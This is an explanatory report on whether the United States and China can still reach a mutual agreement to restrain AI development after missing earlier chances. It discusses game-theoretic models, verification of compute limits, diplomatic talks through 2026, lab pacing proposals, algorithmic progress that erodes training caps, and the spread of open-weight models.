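# Can a missed chance for mutual AI restraint be recovered later?

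## What does it mean to miss a window for AI restraint?

Mutual AI restraint is an arrangement in which rivals each accept a limit on developing or using advanced AI because the other accepts it too. Limits range from requiring each side to notify the other of large training runs to a full halt. Most proposals concern the United States and China, which lead the field by a wide margin, and most focus on frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

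A window for restraint is a period in which rivals would accept an agreement and could check that each side was keeping it. They miss the window if the period ends without an agreement, even if no one knew it was open. Some researchers expect the race to then destroy the conditions for any later deal, while others point out that rivals seldom agree on limits until they have raced for years.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

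Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and still race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns payoffs to this problem in an economic model of a pause between two countries. In each cell below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

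Each figure is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of survival and control, minus 0.8 for developing or 0.2 for pausing. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets ahead. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a mutual race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone takes all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the country that paused gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

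If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. So A advances whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1.0, when both could have had 2.5 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gan chose the figures for illustration, but the dilemma depends only on how they rank.

That order is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute it to advocates of racing and reject it because they think a race raises the risk of catastrophe so much that even the likely winner would be worse off. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would gladly pause if it were confident that the other would. In that case, assurance alone would be enough for both to pause.

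*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that is less favourable to restraint. Two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn only 1 each, so mutual recklessness is better for both before accounting for the risk of disaster it builds up. Mutual care is better only if that risk can rise above about 13%. If two governments both believe the risk is lower than that, neither wants an agreement, so there is no window for them to miss.

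### Compute, algorithmic progress and verification

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. For the largest models, that total has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Compute interests negotiators because it is physical and concentrated in few places. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but then run on a handful, so a limit on training is much easier to police than a limit on use.

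Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, including better training data, that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Its speed is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold saving each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At the tenfold rate, a model that requires a run just over the limit today would need only about 10²⁵ FLOP next year. The same drop would take more than three years at the twofold rate and about seven months at the fiftyfold rate. A compute limit therefore weakens over time unless the parties keep lowering it.

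Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. It matters because states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, as Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In Gan's table, a country that advances in secret (a "breakout") hopes for a payoff of 3.2. If the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both fall back to 1.0, so the risk of detection makes a breakout less tempting.

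*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three tasks for inspectors: finding where the chips are, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model's abilities are genuine. Satellites help with the first task, since large data centres are visible from above, but they reveal little about the software running inside. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance*, calls this gap a fundamental barrier to coordination. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses in a country's own forces.

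### What opens a window, and what closes it

Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible, and they count the ability to verify as part of feasibility. A window for AI restraint similarly requires that leaders on both sides would sign an agreement and that compliance can be checked.

Either can exist without the other. Most AI computing power currently sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could still count much of what they would need to. Yet Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection today. The reverse could also happen. Two governments might take fright at a model that one of them has already trained and agree to delete it. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of today's top open models come to about one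 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted, so each government, though willing, would still have to wonder whether the other had kept one.

The two conditions may also move in opposite directions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game-theoretic model that assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They show that a pause serves each state's own interest once it considers losing control bad enough relative to the benefits of winning. They read expert statements and opinion polls as signs that losing control is increasingly seen as harmful. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that meaningful cooperation will become feasible only after serious incidents. Willingness to agree may well grow, then, as the race goes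 on. If compliance becomes harder to check in the meantime, the period in which both conditions hold could be short or never occur, in which case there would be no window to miss. Even in hindsight, it is hard to prove that rivals missed a window, because that depends on what they would have signed and could have checked.

Windows close in different ways, and the prospects for a later agreement depend heavily on which has happened:

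- Political closure means that leaders will not sign. A war, a change of government or successful lobbying can bring it about, and a later change of government can end it.
- Technical closure means that leaders might sign but could not check or enforce the deal, for instance because too many chips have gone missing. Better inspection tools can sometimes lift it.
- Final closure means that the race has produced an outcome that no agreement can undo, such as a catastrophe or one state's lasting domination of the others.

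The point of no return is the moment after which governments could no longer restrain AI even if they wanted to. They reach it by definition at final closure, but can reach it earlier, at technical closure, if no remedy exists.

Reopening a missed window could mean any of three things. Suppose the missed deal was a cap on the size of training runs, with inspectors in the data centres. The rivals might later sign that same deal. They might sign a weaker one, with a higher cap or only a duty to announce large runs. Or they might limit something else, such as the production of chips or the use of existing models. Once a dangerous model exists, limiting its use would be a heavier burden than the original cap, because governments would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. Almost any two governments that talk to each other could agree to announce training runs, but that would prevent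 very little of the harm that the cap would have prevented.

### The case that the window can close for good

In June 2026 Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the fullest argument that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett asks what would break a regime in which states ban training above a compute threshold. Under this regime, states would also move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. Each state would verify that the others were complying.

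One way to miss the window is to lose track of hardware. If smuggling, ordinary sales and secret stockpiles scatter enough chips, nobody can rule out an unmonitored training run. The risk depends on the absolute number of missing chips, so it can exist even if most of the world's supply is accounted for. Algorithmic progress adds to the problem by reducing the number of chips that a violator needs. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and controlling compute would be pointless. The release of a dangerous model is worse still, because people could then run it on clusters too small to notice. Barnett counts as dangerous any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one. Running a model that can do AI research would also speed up algorithmic progress, further reducing the number of chips needed.

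Barnett sorts fifteen such developments by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
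| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can sustain themselves without people |

None of the five political developments is in the bottom row, and three are in the top one. If the ratings are right, political closure tends to be temporary, while much technical closure lasts. But the ratings are Barnett's judgements and aren't based on measurements. Being "almost impossible to reverse" also matters less for some entries than for others. For example, nobody can unlearn a better training method, but governments can compensate for it for a while by lowering the threshold.

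Barnett's most troubling point is that governments might learn they had passed the point of no return only afterwards. Nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous development on its own. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting a treaty proposal compares the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep the option of restraint open. That follows, but the same uncertainty also prevents anyone from showing that it is already too late, and so doesn't justify giving up.

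The argument applies most strongly to strict agreements. Barnett wants high assurance that nobody is training a dangerous system, and acknowledges that the measures matter less to governments that would accept much lower assurance. A looser agreement could still work with a lot of hardware missing.

### The case that agreement normally comes late

On the opposing view, we should expect a few years of racing without a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union had competed in nuclear arms for four decades before START I, the 1991 treaty that analysts still single out for its steep reductions. Barnett also cites the START treaties as evidence that deeply distrustful powers can accept invasive monitoring. Scharre and Lamberth note that the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty wanted above all to avoid a costly naval arms race.

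Agreements to restrain a race might normally come late. By racing, each side learns how much it loses and how little lasting advantage it gains, and accidents make the danger hard to dismiss. In terms of the payoff table, governments may at first rank the outcomes so that racing looks better for everyone, and adopt the rankings of the prisoner's dilemma or the trust dilemma only through experience. An early agreement would then have been impossible, and there was no window to miss until the rankings changed. Missing a real window doesn't rule out a later treaty either. Larson (2000) argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* that Washington and Moscow passed up numerous chances to control the arms race because neither trusted the other, although their goals were often compatible. They still reached START I, but only after the proliferation of nuclear weapons and the economic damage that Larson attributes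 in part to the lost chances.

This record is a less certain guide to AI. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception among states, and a list of late treaties omits the arms races that ended without one. The Cold War agreements also came when neither side had won and the weapons were objects that inspectors could count. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching it being cut up, but a government that deletes an AI model has no way to show that it kept no copy.

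## Have the United States and China already missed a chance, and what is on offer now?

The official accounts of US–China meetings since 2023 describe talks, a warning channel and promises about military uses of AI, but they mention no offer by either government to limit how capable its own AI may become. Campaigners and AI companies have proposed such limits, and neither government has taken them up. Anyone who claims that the two countries have already missed a chance is therefore assuming they would have agreed to something neither of them formally proposed.

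### Talks begin, lapse and resume

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

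In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to set up government talks on AI, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House described the discussion as candid and constructive in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

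Later accounts are less flattering. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talk drifted to politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch may have been less complete, since the White House listed China's science and industry ministries among the participants. Both explanations come from American sources.

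The two presidents did agree on one point in 2024. When they met in Peru that November, they said that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it lapsed. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes the talks planned for September 2026, 28 months after Geneva, as the first on AI under Trump. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year over those 28 months, they became more than forty times bigger.

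Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no formal announcement at first, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed the plan in public remarks (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). There was little trust between the two governments, and the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale" (Malay Mail, 2026).

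### The labs ask to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace AI development, which means slowing it deliberately without necessarily stopping it. They were particularly concerned about AI systems doing AI research themselves. The statement had nearly 1,400 signatories by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers such tools essential because they would let companies prove they are keeping their promises. But Singer also calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

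Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He announced a precautionary slowdown and suggested placing independent evaluators inside the labs, with access to models, logs and internal communications. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scaled back development too, and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

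Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, said the companies had not agreed on what a "paced" lab would have to limit, which could be the abilities of its models, the compute it uses or the share of its resources that goes into building new systems. He said they also needed a way to check compliance. The government would have to remove regulatory barriers to coordination, bind any company that refused to join and eventually extend the arrangement abroad. Not every frontier developer supported the idea, and some people thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

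Neither government wanted a slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", which Singer attributes partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow. Both were responding to private companies. The US government had not proposed pacing to China, so China was not refusing an American offer.

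### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Officials from the two countries finally discussed AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

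Xi then visited Washington, where the presidents agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and says "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also announced a next round in November.

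How much this matters depends on details the governments left open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel is weaker than even a duty to notify, since it gives each government a way to report an incident but no announced obligation to do so.

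Some people on the Chinese side wanted more. In early October Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, said that the policy window had opened and that both sides were willing. It proposed that the November session settle which incidents each government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one failed to report. It also wanted a shared scale of AI risks, on the grounds that two governments can't coordinate over "major risks" if they define them differently. These would be real obligations, but they concern incident reporting and would not slow AI development.

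The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take strong joint action.

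### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which goes a little beyond warning each other after an accident. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

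Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't record any remark by Trump on the subject. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the wider summit that day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. In his published remarks, Xi named no limit that China would accept, so these reports don't show that China offered restraint and the United States refused it.

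After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the most concrete result of the meeting, but only the American side has described it, and the Chinese account doesn't mention it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he applied the pledge to "any military decisions" at one point and only to major military actions or operations at others. The broad version would go far beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, while the narrow one might exclude most of an army's daily uses of AI. In the same interview, Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement and that American labs must keep their lead.

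It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for a date, and the ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session as scheduled for that month, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session or its results. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted that meeting as the promised exchange.

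Abiri also argued that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### The labs' proposals of 30 November

Both companies returned to the subject at the end of the month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

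OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to an agreement, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Labs would jointly set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The labs still lacked the common standard that Leicht had asked for in September. Their plans also concern what labs should do, and would need government backing to bind a company that refused.

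### Was any of these moments a window?

The table applies the two conditions for a window, willingness and a way to check, to each occasion when someone put a proposal forward.

| Moment | Proposal | Were both governments willing? | Could they have checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Six-month halt to the largest training runs | Neither took it up | No agreed method |
| May to November 2024 | Talks on AI risk, then human control of nuclear launches | Yes for the nuclear pledge; no sign of it for limits on development | No announced method |
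| September 2026 | Pacing, as proposed by AI companies | Both rejected slowing down | Amodei suggested evaluators in the labs; no common standard |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Each would depend largely on what the other chose to report |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Yes, by Bessent's account | No announced method |
| 30 November 2026 | Limits agreed among labs | No known commitment from either | Labs disagree about the yardstick |

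The governments were willing to make only promises that required little sacrifice. Each has its own good reasons to keep a person in charge of its nuclear weapons, and each wants early warning of a dangerous accident abroad. A country would gain far less by breaking such promises than by secretly training a stronger model while its rival holds back. The 2024 and 2026 agreements are therefore weak evidence that either government would have accepted a limit on AI development.

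If Singer is right that verification was still in its infancy in September 2026, it wasn't ready in 2023 either. There were fewer chips to count then, but counting them would have required one government to let in the other's inspectors, and the two had not negotiated this access.

By this test, the record contains no proven chance for a cap or a halt. That doesn't prove there was none, because governments often avoid proposing what they expect a rival to reject, and private conversations may have gone further than the published accounts. The ability to check compliance also depends partly on effort. If the two countries had funded joint work on inspection after Geneva, they might have had a usable method by 2026. A modest deal in 2024, such as a duty to announce very large training runs, is harder to rule out than a cap because it would have required less of both sides.

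The best-documented missed chance is the 28-month gap between rounds of talks, when the United States and China could have been preparing an agreement. They have since resumed that work, but they spent the autumn of 2026 still trying to settle what an incident is and when to report one, questions their officials could have started on in 2024.

Singer thinks Beijing's refusal to slow down may not be permanent either, and could well change as Chinese companies begin to see evidence of potentially catastrophic risk in their own models. Events so far support this forecast only loosely. Within two weeks of the "fearmongering" remark, China had agreed to the incident channel, and Xi called for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, but none of this required a Chinese company to slow down. A change of policy in Beijing would also need a matching one in Washington, where Trump remained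 opposed to new limits even after the Republican losses in the November elections. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

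## Does the spread of algorithms and open models make later limits unenforceable?

If Washington and Beijing change their minds in a few years and agree to cap the size of training runs, any given cap will limit capabilities less than it would today, because training methods will have improved. Governments can offset that for a while by lowering the cap. Models that developers have openly released by then are harder to deal with, because no later agreement can take them back.

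### How better methods wear down a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has drafted a full treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ban starts slightly below the compute used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave room for better algorithms.

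The draft also requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so breaking the ban with unmonitored hardware is impractical at first, but they would need only a week to perform 10²².

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the treaty starts would take about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP a year later and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years.

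| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 4.2 | 1 × 10²² | 1 week |

If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, it will take about 4.2 years to fall a hundredfold and reach the treaty's lower threshold. After that, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could train the model in a week without telling anyone and without breaking the treaty.

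Governments can respond by lowering the thresholds. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower them immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. But lower thresholds bring smaller clusters under inspection, and Scher and colleagues expect those with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

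### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of about 230 models, the latest from 2023. More recent estimates differ widely.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, each of which uses a single training recipe. They attributed the industry's remaining improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability sixfold each year, but the evidence is thin. The two older Llama families give estimates of four- or fivefold and the newest gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no reduction to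 fiftyfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and found efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that average is on the falling cost of running models, which bears less directly on a cap on training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the savings from individual inventions between 2012 and 2023 and found a gain of about 2.1-fold a year.

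| Estimate | Yearly saving | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 6.2 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2.0 |

The sixfold estimate is probably the most useful for a training cap, since it measures training compute directly and includes models from 2025. At that rate, governments signing in 2028 would need a cap of about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 216 times lower, to get the protection that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have given in 2025. That is less than half the size at which the draft currently requires developers to report a training run.

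A low cap still delays the point at which a dangerous model can be trained within it. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. At the sixfold annual rate, that requirement would take almost four years to fall to 10²⁴ and more than six to fall to 10²².

### Would a cap also slow the algorithms?

All these rates come from years when developers were also using far more compute each year. If better methods depend on that growth, a treaty that stops it would also slow the improvements that make its limits harder to enforce.

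Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular algorithmic improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total saving at small scale was less than a hundredfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period.

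Much of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would reduce the compute needed for a large 2023 training run 352-fold. That switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Improvements that help equally at every size add up to only 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9% a year. If those were the only gains left under a treaty, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about fifty years.

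That is far too optimistic a basis for a treaty. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and the study didn't cover better training data, reasoning models or most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. The draft's thresholds also aren't small by the study's standards. The 2023 runs in the extrapolation used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer obeying the treaty would keep nearly all the savings found so far. The developer would lose the chance to discover methods whose benefits appear only in larger runs.

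The AI Futures Project has modelled what happens if the compute available for training and experiments stops growing. In its model, AI takes over the coding work in AI research in 2030 if compute keeps growing, and in 2039 if growth stops at the start of 2027. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the forecasters attribute roughly 70% of the growth in research effort to growth in compute for experiments.

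In the model, stopping growth two years later, at the start of 2029, delays automated coding by only about one year, to March 2031, instead of about nine. By 2029 the labs have many more chips, which keep running after growth stops. The later stop still helps, because it lengthens the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 1.3 years to four. These results depend on one set of assumptions, some of which rest on interviews and surveys, but the earlier stopping date is now only weeks away.

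AI systems that do research could offset some of the slowdown. Tadepalli modelled AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, and software progress still kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is the bottleneck that produces the long delay in the AI Futures Project's result.

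### How followers keep up

Other developers get a leading developer's advances in several ways. They read its papers and hire its staff, who know which ideas worked and which failed. They can train their own models on its model's answers to a very large number of questions, a technique called distillation. They can also steal its code or weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

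Whether a treaty's cap on training can stop a follower depends on what the follower has obtained. Someone who learns a method from a paper or a new colleague still has to train a model, so the cap can still stop them. Distillation makes the training easier but doesn't remove the need for it. Someone with stolen or published weights already has a trained model, so the cap can't stop them from using it.

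The best open models are currently a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Several major open models since 2024 had similar lags when they came out, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The lag behind the true frontier is probably longer, since labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

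Other measures also suggest a somewhat larger gap:

- Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by between four and 14 months at different times, according to Epoch AI.
- In cyber capabilities, open models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- Public benchmarks make open models look closer than they are, by almost a factor of two, according to *how far behind are open models*.

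The gap may also soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

With a gap of three to nine months, if governments began negotiating only after an American lab had trained a dangerous model, a Chinese or open equivalent could exist before they finished. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

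But the small gap doesn't show that followers could keep pace under a treaty. The companies behind the best open models train them in large data centres, and a treaty that included China would cap their training runs too. Once the leaders stopped, distillation could bring followers up to the leaders' last model but no further. MIRI accepts that a country outside the treaty could eventually cancel out the coalition's compute advantage by improving its algorithms, but expects this to take many years for a state with few chips.

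### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them has a complete working copy. The copy runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer can't switch it off. A government could order websites to remove the file, but it would have no list of the people who already had it, and any one of them could share it again.

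Open models can already do things that a government might want to prevent. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Restricting chips doesn't help for long. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach a given level of frontier performance within a year.

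Scher and colleagues concede that the spread of open models restricts what a later treaty could enforce. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of the weights would be public before any treaty began. Their draft treaty therefore lets people keep using these models. It bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, to stop people from turning an old model into a much better one. Better algorithms would weaken this limit as well. The draft's definition of frontier methods also leaves out techniques that don't change the weights, such as better prompts, so people could keep finding ways to improve a released model's performance.

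Each release therefore raises the minimum level of capability that will remain available under a later treaty. Governments can still prevent the most dangerous abilities by limiting new training if no released model has them yet. Once a released model does, governments can only limit large-scale use and prepare defences.

### Could the know-how fade?

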